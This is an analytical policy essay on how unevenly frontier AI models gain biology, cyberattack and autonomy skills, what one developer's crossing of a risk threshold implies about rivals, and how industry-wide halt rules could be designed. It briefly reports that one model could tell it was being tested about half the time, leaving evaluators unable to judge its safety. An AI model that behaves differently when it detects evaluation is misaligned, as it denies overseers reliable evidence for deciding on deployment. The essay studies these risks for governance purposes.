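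Some evidence also suggests that facts are a smaller part of cyberattack skill. Amazon tested its Nova Premier model on security knowledge and on forty capture-the-flag puzzles. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reported a clear improvement in knowledge but no increase in the number of puzzles solved. With only forty puzzles, a score can move by about eight percentage points through luck, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

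*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) gave agents varying amounts of written know-how for 15 security puzzles, from none to a comprehensive guide. Agents given more know-how did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). An earlier study had found that written know-how raised success by 4.5 points in software engineering and 51.9 points in healthcare. The security experiment was small, with 45 runs for each amount of help. If agents solved half the puzzles without help, their success rate would have had to rise to about 78% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

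Both results fit the idea that models already know the facts about cyberattack and are limited by how well they can apply them. Neither proves that a model would keep the skill if the facts were removed, since the facts might be necessary even if they aren't sufficient. But if the idea is right, the filter that works on biology would be much less effective at limiting cyberattack skill.

### Training for cyberattack on purpose

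Good attack data are scarce, according to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), which argues for building this skill so that defenders can use it. Public databases describe known flaws, but records of complex real attacks are hard to get, partly because releasing them raises ethical problems, and labelling examples takes expert time. Security work also depends on specialised tools, and most agents fall back on the general ones they know. If the paper is right, a developer that pays for data and practice should build stronger cyberattack capabilities than one with an equally good general model.

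*Feyospace-v1* (2026), an account of how one team trained cyber models, reports a small experiment in which further training on examples of exploit development raised Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's score on exploit stages from 12.96% to 19.05%. The model has 125 billion parameters but uses about 6 billion at a time. The percentages match 85 and 125 of the 656 stages in ExploitBench (41 flaws with 16 stages each). In the two cases the paper describes in detail, the model completed half of the stages but did not reach the highest levels.

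The extra training raised the number of completed stages by almost half, which is the clearest evidence here that specialised data add skill. But the model reached only about the level CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2, a general model (21.4%), and stayed far below Mythos Preview (57.2%). The comparison is rough because the testers used different settings. Even so, a modest amount of specialised training improved a small model by much less than the gap between a small model and a leading one.

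The gains from the companies' own cyber models are harder to determine. *Feyospace-v1* lists OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5 Cyber at 85.6% and Anthropic's general model, Mythos Preview, at 83.1% on a suite of 1,507 tasks. If each score comes from one attempt per task, the 2.5-point gap is about 1.9 standard errors, so GPT-5.5 Cyber was probably slightly ahead on that test.

A cyber version of a model could score higher because it learned more about attacks or because it refuses fewer requests. Refusals alone can make a large difference, as SecureBio's tests of two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol showed in biology. Testing whether GPT-5.5 Cyber is more skilled would require comparing it with ordinary GPT-5.5 after removing that model's refusals too, with the same tools and token budget. If the scores were equal, the cyber version would reflect OpenAI's policy on who may do what with its models, and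 would add no evidence about what the company can build.

Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber has the same problem in another form, because some of its success came from the software around the model.

OpenAI has also made a cyber-trained version of an open-weight model to see how dangerous malicious users could make it. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) leaves that version out of the results for college-level puzzles because its training data included them. Good cyber problems are so scarce that specialised models are especially likely to have been trained on the test problems. A high score from a specialised model is therefore more suspect than the same score from a general one.

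### Does a focus on coding raise cyber skill too?

Epoch AI attributes the unusual strengths of Anthropic's models to the company's concentration on programming agents. Attacking and repairing software both require understanding code, and METR's time horizons mostly measure performance on long programming tasks. A company that sells coding agents might therefore lead in both cyberattack and autonomy.

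Mythos Preview fits the explanation that attack skill comes from skill at coding and long tasks. It beat GPT-5.5 at software repair and exploit development, and it had the longest time horizon METR had measured. AISI's broader explanation, that attack skill comes from general progress, fits the near-tie between OpenAI and Anthropic in April 2026.

Other results don't fit the idea that a coding focus raises both. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 at software repair but did much worse on capture-the-flag puzzles, and Opus 4.6 had a long time horizon but no lead on AISI's short cyber tasks. *Feyospace-v1* compared versions of models from the same family, some with extra training in coding, and concluded that this training "does not reliably transfer" to interactive security puzzles. The training's effect ranged from a clear improvement to a substantial decline, depending on whether the examples taught the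 reasoning that security work needs.

Comparisons within a model family are the best evidence on this question because they hold more constant than comparisons between companies. They are still not full experiments if the developers changed other things between versions. They also cover puzzles, which draw on cryptography and forensics as well as programming, and exploit development may be different. Opus 4.8 was close behind GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, so its weakness was mostly in the puzzles. Coding practice may help most with the parts of cyberattack that resemble programming.

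The data from April 2026 also don't show whether a company's cyber skill is a by-product of general ability or the result of deliberate effort. In what Epoch AI calls the contingent world, abilities improve separately, and a company has to work for every percentage point on every test. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar customers, and both could have bought security training data in the same year without announcing it. Their models' cyber scores would then rise together whether or not general ability caused the rise.

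For autonomy the link with coding focus is much safer, at least for the software tasks that METR mostly uses.

### Why was Kimi K3 weak at exploit development?

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 looked nearly as strong as the best American models on general tests but completed no full exploit. The news site The Decoder suggests that the cause was distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model, but the link to the cyber scores is The Decoder's own inference.

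The argument is that someone who collects answers from Claude can easily get millions on general knowledge, programming and agent work, but few on exploit development, because Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests. A model trained on those answers would become strong in general and stay weak at exploits. UK AISI and CAISI turned off the American models' filters for their tests, so they measured a skill that a copier could not have learned from the public service, because it rarely appears in the service's answers.

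There are at least three other explanations:

- Moonshot's own general scores for Kimi K3 may have been too high, in which case its cyber skill may simply match its real general ability.
- Moonshot may have spent little on security training. Attack data are hard to get for everyone, and a company that wants coding customers has more profitable uses for its money. This would leave the same gap whether or not the company copied anyone.
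- Complete exploits may require a level of general ability that no open-weight model had reached. GLM-5.2 also completed none of them. A model slightly below that level would earn partial credit on many flaws and finish none, which is what Kimi K3 did.

Biology results can partly test whether distillation from Claude left gaps wherever Claude refuses. Claude models also refuse many hazardous biology questions, so if it did, Kimi K3 should have a gap there too. On SecureBio's human pathogens test, Kimi K3 was level with four other open-weight models and about four points behind GPT-5.5, a difference of less than one standard error on 100 questions. It also scored below GLM-5.2 in virology, but that difference was within the range of chance.

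This is weak evidence against the distillation explanation, because the gaps might appear only in skills that a model gets mainly from later training. A model can learn facts about pathogens from published papers in pretraining, but exploit development probably needs practice that textbooks don't provide.

Private tests of general ability would be the cheapest next step, since they would show whether Kimi K3 is as good as Moonshot claims. If it is, researchers could train the public weights on a modest set of security examples, much as *Feyospace-v1* did with Qwen. A large gain would mean that Kimi K3 already had the ability and lacked only the examples. A gain of about six points, like Qwen's, would leave Kimi K3 at 38%, half the American leaders' 76%, and would favour the third explanation.

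Neither step could show why the examples were missing. To test whether distillation can cause such a gap, researchers could distill two small models from the same teacher, one with the teacher's filters on and one with them off, and see whether the first is weaker than the second only in cyberattack. Finding out whether distillation caused the gap in Kimi K3 would require Moonshot's training records. For now, the distillation explanation is plausible but has little direct evidence.

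### How separable is each domain?

A domain is separable if a developer can raise or lower a model's skill in it without much effect on the model's other skills. In a more separable domain, a model's skill depends more on its developer's choices and less on its general ability.

| Domain | What the evidence suggests | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, factual knowledge | Filtering removes much of it at little cost to other abilities | Good: controlled experiments by several teams, but on small or weak models |
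| Biology, models of sequences | Filtering works at first but further training may undo it | Moderate: several studies, with modest model ability |
| Cyberattack | Extra training raises skill; removing it without harming ordinary security and coding work looks difficult | Weak: one small training experiment, one removal experiment that measured text prediction |
| Autonomy | Hard to hold down without damaging the product | Very weak: reasoning only, no experiment |

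O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works on precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, and fails on general tendencies that a model can pick up anywhere. Filtering toxic text, for example, has not reliably made models better behaved, and in some studies it made them easier to manipulate. Much hazardous biology is precise knowledge from a few documents, which might be why biology comes first in this order. Cyberattack depends partly on this kind of knowledge, such as the details of a particular flaw, but the ability to notice a new flaw probably comes from reading a great deal of ordinary code.

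Autonomy doesn't fit either category. It includes planning, recovering from mistakes and using tools, which appear in almost all agent training. Chen and colleagues propose filtering out papers that describe how an AI system might deceive its developers or sabotage their work, which they think might make a model less able to do either. They did not test the filtering, and it would not change the model's ability to carry out long tasks.

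Commercial incentives also make a developer most likely to deliberately limit a model's abilities in biology and least likely to limit its autonomy. Few customers would notice if a model lost the most dangerous parts of virology. Security firms would notice if it could no longer find flaws, and almost every business customer would notice if it gave up on long tasks. Among developers of similar general ability, the largest differences in biology could come from what they remove, and the largest differences in cyberattack from what they add.

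## What does one developer's crossing in one domain say about the others?

One developer's crossing is useful evidence about its rivals in the same domain, but it is imperfect because a developer's choices about data and training can make its models better or worse in that domain than their general ability predicts. A rival that is a few months behind in general ability will probably cross within a year, but a predicted date could easily be wrong by four months. A crossing in cyberattack is much weaker evidence about biology, even in the same company's models.

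### The argument from one crossing to the next

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, commentators quickly inferred that its rivals would develop similar cyber skills. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, expected this of OpenAI and Google, and noted that Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American models within months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, made the same inference and estimated that Chinese models were seven months behind. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a draft of Anthropic's own announcement called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and also predicted a wave of similar models.

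The argument has three premises:

- The rival's models have about the same general ability as the leader's.
- Skill in the domain follows general ability.
- Both companies' models would get comparable results from the same test, against the same threshold.

If all three are true, the rival has already crossed or is about to. Each is only partly true.

### Are rivals close in general ability?

OpenAI and Anthropic are close. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's general index for about a year, but the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and The Decoder reports that the median time on top has been about seven weeks. Two or three companies can take turns at the top while the others stay well back, so not every rival is necessarily seven weeks behind.

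How far other developers appear to lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched each open model to the earliest closed model with the same score on Artificial Analysis' index, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. CAISI's estimates, which are probably more accurate, put them eight and six months behind. The two estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's general capability differ by almost six months, which is longer than most of the lags people want to predict.

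Outsiders also don't know what a company has yet to release. In April, CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, repeated reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic in building a comparable model. But on 8 April Axios (2026) cited a source who said OpenAI was already finalising one, and GPT-5.5 came out that month. Information about a rival's unreleased models is therefore better evidence than any estimate based on the models it sells.

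### Does domain skill follow general ability?

In Epoch AI's data, tests in different subjects rank models in similar orders, though the agreement is weaker among models released at about the same time. The best evidence that this holds for cyberattack is AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded its earlier trend for cyber skill. If Anthropic's result had come entirely from a training method only it used, OpenAI's model would not have beaten the trend in the same month.

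The surges differed in size, however. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). The two models came out in the same month, so Anthropic's advantage on this index was about four months.

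Only the part of a surge that the companies don't share makes prediction harder. If each company's domain-specific deviation has a standard deviation of s months, and the two deviations have a correlation of ρ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

s √(2(1 − ρ))

If s is 4 months, this is 5.7 months if the deviations are unrelated, 4 months if ρ is 0.5, and 2.5 months if ρ is 0.8. Nobody has measured ρ. The joint surge in April suggests that it is above zero, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic in cyberattack.

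### Would the same test give both companies comparable results?

At first, even good tests made it look as though GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview in exploit development, when OpenAI was still months behind. Epoch AI attributes this to some testers having an early version of Mythos Preview and to tests that were nearly saturated.

A single cyber threshold can also cover some skills that are more widespread among developers than others. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead at developing exploits, but the evidence that it led at finding vulnerabilities is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, as companies began using Mythos Preview to check their own software. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so more searching could explain much of the rise. AISLE, a start-up,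 claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

How a threshold is worded affects what one developer's crossing implies about the others. If the threshold had been finding software flaws, Mythos Preview's crossing would have been good evidence that rivals had crossed it too. If it had been producing working exploits, the nearest rival might still have been several months away.

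### A worked example in months

Suppose that developer A crosses a cyber threshold in month 0 and that B is three months behind A in general ability. Assume for now that A's cyber skill is exactly what its general ability predicts. B's skill may be better or worse than its general ability predicts, by an amount that follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of s months. If g is B's general lag, the chance that B has crossed by month t is

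P = Φ((t − g) / s)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number.

If s = 4, the chance that B has already crossed in month 0 is 23%, because (0 − 3)/4 is −0.75 and 23% of the curve lies below −0.75. In month 6, (6 − 3)/4 is 0.75, and the chance is 77%. If s = 1, the same calculation gives −3 and 3, and the chances are about 0.1% in month 0 and 99.9% in month 6.

| Months after A crosses | s = 1 month | s = 4 months | s = 8 months |
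|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 23% | 35% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 77% | 65% |
| 12 | nearly 100% | 99% | 87% |

Unevenness affects the timing of B's crossing much more than whether B crosses. In every column, B's most likely date is three months after A. With s at 1, B has a 95% chance of crossing between one and five months after A. With s at 4, that range runs from about five months before A to eleven months after.

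The example's most important assumption is that B keeps advancing at A's pace. If B progressed at half that pace, it would take six months to close a three-month gap. Distillation from A's models could speed B up, and Just Security credits distillation with part of Chinese companies' record of catching up.

The bell curve also leaves out developers' deliberate choices. A company that filters hazardous biology from its training data may stay below a biology threshold for years, but a bell curve with s at 4 makes a delay of one extra year almost impossible. So the claim that unevenness mostly affects timing is much more reliable for cyberattack than for biology.

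*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much, because no scale guarantees that equal steps are equal gains in ability. This affects some measurements of skill in months. Epoch AI has to convert a gap on its index into time to get "seven months ahead of trend", so that figure could change with a different scale. A lag found by matching a model to an earlier one is largely unaffected, because it needs only the order of the scores.

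### Which lags bear on the four-month figure?

Nobody has measured the standard deviation directly. The closest evidence is the difference between a model's lead or lag in one domain and its general lead or lag.

| Comparison | General ability | One domain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and the leading models | 6 months behind | Cyber: 4 months behind | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading models | 8 months behind | Short cyber tasks: 5 months behind | 3 months |
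| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | Astra 2 points ahead | Software: Astra 3 points behind | 5 points, or about 4 months |

The last row treats five index points as one doubling of the time horizon, or about four months, and software is only a stand-in for autonomy. The DeepSeek figures come from two institutes, CAISI for general ability and AISI for cyber, so their different tests may explain some of that three-month difference. The difference almost disappears on AISI's cyber range, where DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind.

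Anthropic's four-month advantage over GPT-5.5 on the cyber index also bears on the figure, but part of it may be a lead in general ability rather than a deviation. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's general index had been rising unusually fast since October 2025.

These cases suggest that 4 months is a reasonable but slightly high guess for the lag in cyberattack, and 2 to 3 months is also plausible. They cover only a few models, and errors in the tests inflate the differences. There is no similar evidence for biology, because SecureBio's reports on the OpenAI models give scores, not lags in months.

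### Why the first model to cross overstates its rivals

The example assumed that A's cyber skill matched its general ability, which is unlikely for the first model to cross. A model can cross first because it is generally ahead, unusually strong in cyberattack, or both, but one that is unusually weak in cyberattack will rarely be first. The first crossing is therefore a biased sample, just as the winner of a race probably had a good day as well as being a good runner.

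If n developers have equal general ability and independent deviations with a standard deviation of s, the best of them is ahead of its general level by an expected

s × cₙ

where cₙ is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve. For five developers, c₅ is 1.16, so with s at 4 months the leader's expected advantage is about 4.7 months. This is the lead over what its general ability predicts. Its expected lead over the runner-up is only about 2.7 months, because the runner-up of five was probably strong in cyberattack too.

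A rule that covers three domains is more likely to pick up an extreme case than a rule that covers one. With five developers and three domains there are 15 developer-and-domain pairs, c₁₅ is 1.74, and the best pair is about 6.9 months ahead. This assumes that the thresholds are set so that a typical developer would reach all three at about the same date. If the cyber threshold is much easier than the others, the first crossing will nearly always be in cyberattack, and the lead will be closer to 4.7 months. The lead is also smaller if a company's strengths are correlated across domains. For example, a focus on coding might improve both cyberattack and autonomy capabilities, and the 15 pairs would then behave like a smaller number of independent ones.

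Selection changes the worked example a good deal. Suppose A is three months ahead of four equal rivals in general ability, all five deviations are independent with s at 4, and a tester checks everyone and finds that A is the first to cross. A's expected deviation is then about 3.1 months, less than the 4.7 it would be without a general lead, because A needs less luck to be first. Each rival's expected deviation is slightly negative, since a rival with a strong positive one would probably have crossed before A. The average rival should cross about 6.9 months after A, rather than the three months that A's general lead alone would suggest.

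| Months after A crosses | Chance that a given rival has crossed, ignoring selection | Chance if A was the first of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 77% | 46% |
| 12 | 99% | 88% |

The 0% in the last column holds only if the tester has checked all five companies' models, including unreleased ones. If A is only the first to announce a crossing, a rival may already have crossed without saying so, and the true figure lies between the two columns. When s is 1 month, selection hardly matters, because A would nearly always be first on general ability alone.

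In this calculation, company A crosses first only about 41% of the time, even with a three-month general lead. Which company crosses first is therefore weak evidence about who is ahead in general.

Luck in testing adds to the bias. A model that happens to do well in ten attempts at a cyber range is more likely to be the first to pass the threshold, and its score will tend to fall on a retest.

Mythos Preview fits this account fairly well. It was seven months ahead of trend. If that made it the most extreme of five developers, the implied standard deviation is 7/1.16, or 6 months. If it was the most extreme of 15 developer-and-domain pairs, the implied standard deviation is 4 months. This rough check can't confirm the figure, because Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview is wide and some of the seven months may be due to general ability.

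Selection also makes Anthropic's forecast that rivals would need six to 18 months to catch up look more reasonable. The forecast was too long for solving short puzzles, a skill the companies shared, but may have been about right for exploit development, where Mythos Preview was most unusual.

### Does a cyber crossing say anything about biology?

It does, but only through general ability. Suppose that A crosses a cyber threshold L months earlier than anyone expected. Part of the surprise comes from A being generally stronger than people thought, and that part applies to biology as well. The rest is specific to cyberattack. If companies' general leads vary with a standard deviation of G months and domain-specific deviations with s, the expected general part is

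L × G² / (G² + s²)

If L = 7, G = 2 and s = 4, the general part is 7 × 4/20, or 1.4 months, so A's biology crossing should come about six weeks earlier than previously expected. If s were 1, the general part would be 5.6 months, and a surprise in cyberattack would be a serious warning about biology. How well a crossing in one domain predicts a crossing in another therefore depends almost entirely on how uneven developers' skills are.

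This calculation gives how much earlier the biology crossing will come, but not its date, which also depends on where each threshold lies. OpenAI declared its models High in cyberattack seven months after biology and nine months before AI self-improvement. These dates partly reflect caution, but they show that a single company's crossings can be well over a year apart. A company's cyber crossing also can't help predict its biology crossing if the biology crossing came first.

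Results from single models are consistent with this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research separately. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, while Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* notes that Google cannot rule out that the same model has reached various thresholds. The coding model in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* did no better than similar open models in chemistry and biology. AISI warns against using its cyber comparison to draw inferences about other capabilities.

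Developer A's crossing in another domain is even weaker evidence about the biology capability of a rival, B. A's general lead does not make B's models any better at biology. A's crossing is a reason to expect B to cross the biology threshold sooner only if it shows that the whole industry is advancing faster than expected, as the joint surge of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 may have done.

The worked example can be extended to this case. B's biology date then depends on three uncertain quantities: its general lag, its own deviation in biology, and how much harder the biology threshold is than the cyber one. Suppose that B is three months behind, that its deviation has a standard deviation of 4 months, and that the two thresholds are equally hard on the best estimate, but that this estimate has a standard deviation of 6 months. The combined uncertainty is

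√(4² + 6²) = 7.2 months

When A crosses the cyber threshold, the chance that B has already crossed the biology threshold is then 34%, rising to 66% six months later. The same steps gave 23% and 77% for B crossing the cyber threshold. The calculation ignores selection and any filtering by B, both of which would make an early biology crossing less likely.

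## How could a halt triggered by one domain be designed?

When one company's model crosses a threshold in cyberattack, its closest rivals are probably within months of crossing it too, but the crossing is poor evidence of how capable any company's models are in biology. A halt rule has to act on this partial evidence, so it can stop companies whose models are nowhere near dangerous, or let a company keep training a model that already is. How often it makes each mistake depends on which companies and what work it stops, and on what a company must show before it can resume.

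### One crossing, five possible rules

Suppose that developer A crosses a shared cyber threshold in month 0. If nobody stopped, B would cross in month 3 and C in month 15. Good enough safeguards for a model at that level take six months to build, and all three developers start building them in month 0. Testers need a month to confirm any later crossing, about as long as OpenAI took with Astra.

The table covers the six months until the safeguards are ready. A month counts as needless if the rule stops a company whose models would have stayed below the threshold that month. It counts as dangerous if a company trains a model past the threshold without safeguards. The last rule has two versions because the second crossing could be by another developer or in another domain.

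| Rule | Needless months | Dangerous months | What someone must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt all frontier training worldwide | 9 (B 3, C 6) | 0 | That no large training run continues anywhere |
| Halt only a developer that has crossed | 0 | 1 (B) | Each developer's skill, including its unreleased models |
| Halt all until each passes a cyber test | 4 (B 3, C 1) | 0 | Every developer's result on the same test |
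| Stop only cyber training | No full stops | 6 (A) | What each training run is for |
| Halt all once a second developer crosses | 2 (C) | 5 (A 4, B 1) | Two separate crossings |
| Halt all once one developer crosses in a second domain | 0 | 9 (A 6, B 3) | Results in every domain |

Halting only the developer that crossed looks best here because it leads to just one bad month. But a regulator who thinks a dangerous month does more than four times the harm of a needless one should prefer to make everyone pass a test. The results also depend on one rule binding all three companies and on the companies testing honestly. If B were outside the rule, it would train for three dangerous months instead of one.

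### Halt everyone

A worldwide halt doesn't require anyone to judge which companies are close behind. It stops B three months before B would have crossed the threshold, and it also stops any company that has crossed in secret or whose tests were too weak to show that it had crossed. If C trailed in cyberattack but was about to cross a biology threshold, the halt would delay that too, even if nobody was looking for it.

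C bears most of the burden, losing six months although it is 15 months from the threshold. C therefore has the best reason to stay out, and without C the halt is no longer worldwide. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes the first reason as an objection to a one-sided pause and wants Amodei to state whether a pause including every relevant party would be desirable.

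In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) takes the opposite position for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

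How much a developer outside the halt would gain depends on how it keeps up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them, such as by training on their outputs or copying their proven methods. The article concludes that American companies would lose part of their lead, but probably not all of it, if their compute or their use of AI in research were limited. A complete halt of six months would erase nearly the whole lead if Chinese companies kept their pace, though they would probably slow down as they ran out of new American models to learn from.

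To verify a worldwide halt, inspectors have to know where the large clusters of AI chips are and what is running on them. They don't need to test any model, so treaty drafts can omit capability thresholds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a long international halt, published one such draft in November 2025, and Lifland cites it as an example of the deal he has in mind. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the total computation in a training run and track chips to check compliance. Lifland would also rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds.

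A compute limit applies equally to A, B and C, whether they are strong in cyberattack or biology. But it doesn't measure danger, and it weakens over time. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a fixed limit would allow models that would once have needed eight times as much compute. As ChinaTalk points out, each step up in ability also takes a multiple of the compute of the step before, so even a limit that takes away a large share of a company's compute may slow it less than one might expect.

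### Halt only the developer that crossed

Most companies' own policies work this way. Meta's policy, as quoted by METR, commits the company to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. OpenAI's requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. Amodei's proposed legislation would let the government enforce such a stop. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), this power would also cover a model's use inside the company, and the authorities would have to follow a clear procedure. Lifland supports this power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of assessing risk is still weak.

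This rule stops a company based on direct evidence about that company. C loses nothing, and B loses nothing until its own models are dangerous. The rule also gives companies a reason to prepare, since a company that has its safeguards ready before it crosses the threshold never has to stop.

The main objection to such a halt is that it penalises the company that crosses first and admits it. By month 4, when testers confirm B's crossing, B's models are a month past the threshold and A's haven't moved. A company that tests late, or gives its models too few tokens in the test, keeps training for longer. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, therefore say that interventions should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes the same problem from a company's side.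 Each week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first.

Outsiders also have to check that the company stopped. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The post accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic also disclosed the delay in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

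### Clauses about competitors

The policies that mention rivals mostly loosen a company's duties when a rival behaves badly. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

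Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause. Rodriguez reads it as permission to cut corners whenever someone else does. The clause is narrower than that because it sets four conditions, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them. The clause also applies only when a rival releases a system, so it would not apply if B crossed the threshold and kept its model for internal use.

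Anthropic's policy changed in the same direction. It had committed to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a rewritten policy had dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition is hard to apply when capabilities are uneven, because whether a developer has a significant lead can depend on the test. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI at developing exploits but not on short cyber puzzles, and its rank in biology was unclear.

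Together, these clauses would weaken a halt that applied to only one developer. If A stopped and B released an unsafe model, A's policy might allow A to start again with weaker safeguards. A law that bound A and B equally would remove this reason for restarting, but it could not bind companies in countries without such a law.

### Halt everyone until each passes a test

When A crosses the threshold, all three companies stop for a month of testing. C is clearly below the threshold and resumes in month 1. In the table, a company is assumed to pass only if it is at least four months from the threshold, so B stays stopped until its safeguards are ready. Without this safety margin, B would resume in month 1 and cross in month 4, two months before its safeguards were finished.

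The nearest published scheme is *Coordinated Pausing* by Alaga and Schuett (2023), two researchers on AI governance. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its research and development. Other developers hear about the result and pause related work. The companies then study the capability and put precautions in place, and each resumes only when it reaches set safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

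- Companies pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Companies agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests several companies' models, and all of them agree to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires the tests and the pause.

They consider the scheme promising but warn that an agreement among competitors to stop work could break antitrust law. The legal version would largely avoid this problem because governments would order the pause.

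Such a rule has the advantage of treating A's crossing as a reason to check B without assuming the result. A general lag of a few months leaves a wide range of possible dates for B's crossing, and a month of testing narrows that range with much less burden than a six-month halt. In the table, the rule prevents every dangerous month, as the worldwide halt does, with fewer than half as many months of needless halting.

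The worst weakness of this design is that it tests companies only in the domain that triggered the halt. Suppose C, the weakest of the three in cyberattack, was two months from a biology threshold when A crossed the cyberattack threshold. C would pass the cyber test, resume in month 1 and cross the biology threshold in month 3 with a new certificate. Testing every company in every domain would fix this but would take longer, and no biology test can yet rank all the leading companies.

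The rule also depends on testers who can examine every company's best unreleased model at once, with the same budgets and tools. Even then, testers may not reach a verdict. According to Rodriguez, researchers found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. They told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. The rule would have to settle beforehand how to treat an unclear result. Companies would gain from being hard to test if it counted as a pass, but work on the strongest models might never resume if it counted as a failure.

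OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 resembles this rule but has a general trigger. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of shared thresholds. At the first, they would mainly have to show that they can reliably monitor their models' behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and that outsiders cannot verify the published ones. The proposal also doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

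Triggering the halt with a measure of general ability, such as perplexity, would avoid the problem of developer C's biology capability if hazardous skill always rose with general ability. When it doesn't, perplexity would not reflect the extra training a company had given its model in cyberattack.

European rules also let one model's results affect the treatment of another, but by reducing the testing required. Under the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice, a company can skip some requirements, including tests by independent outside evaluators, if it shows that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been through a full risk assessment or been on the market before the chapter appeared. The company must also know the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards well. The Code assumes that a company knows its own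 models this well, but a rival's closed model would rarely qualify.

The Code has no matching category for similarly dangerous models. According to the text METR quotes, the Code's risk tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Both requirements concern the signatory's own model, so if A crossed one of its tiers, B's tiers would not change.

### Stop only the training that feeds the domain

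A narrower rule would stop all three companies from training models on cyberattack tasks and let everything else continue. Whether this works depends on how much of a model's cyber skill comes from such training. Suppose that a share f of ordinary cyber progress comes from dedicated cyber training and the rest from general improvement. A company that is d months from the threshold would then cross after

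d / (1 − f)

months. If safeguards take T months to build, the restriction keeps the company below the threshold for long enough only if

f ≥ 1 − d / T

For B, d is 3 and T is 6, so at least half of its cyber progress would have to come from dedicated training for the halt to hold it back until month 6. If the true share were 20%, B would cross in month 3.75 instead of month 3. For A, which has already crossed, any share below 100% would let its model keep improving past the threshold, though more slowly. The table uses a share of one half, which is just enough to hold B back but leaves A training dangerously for all six months.

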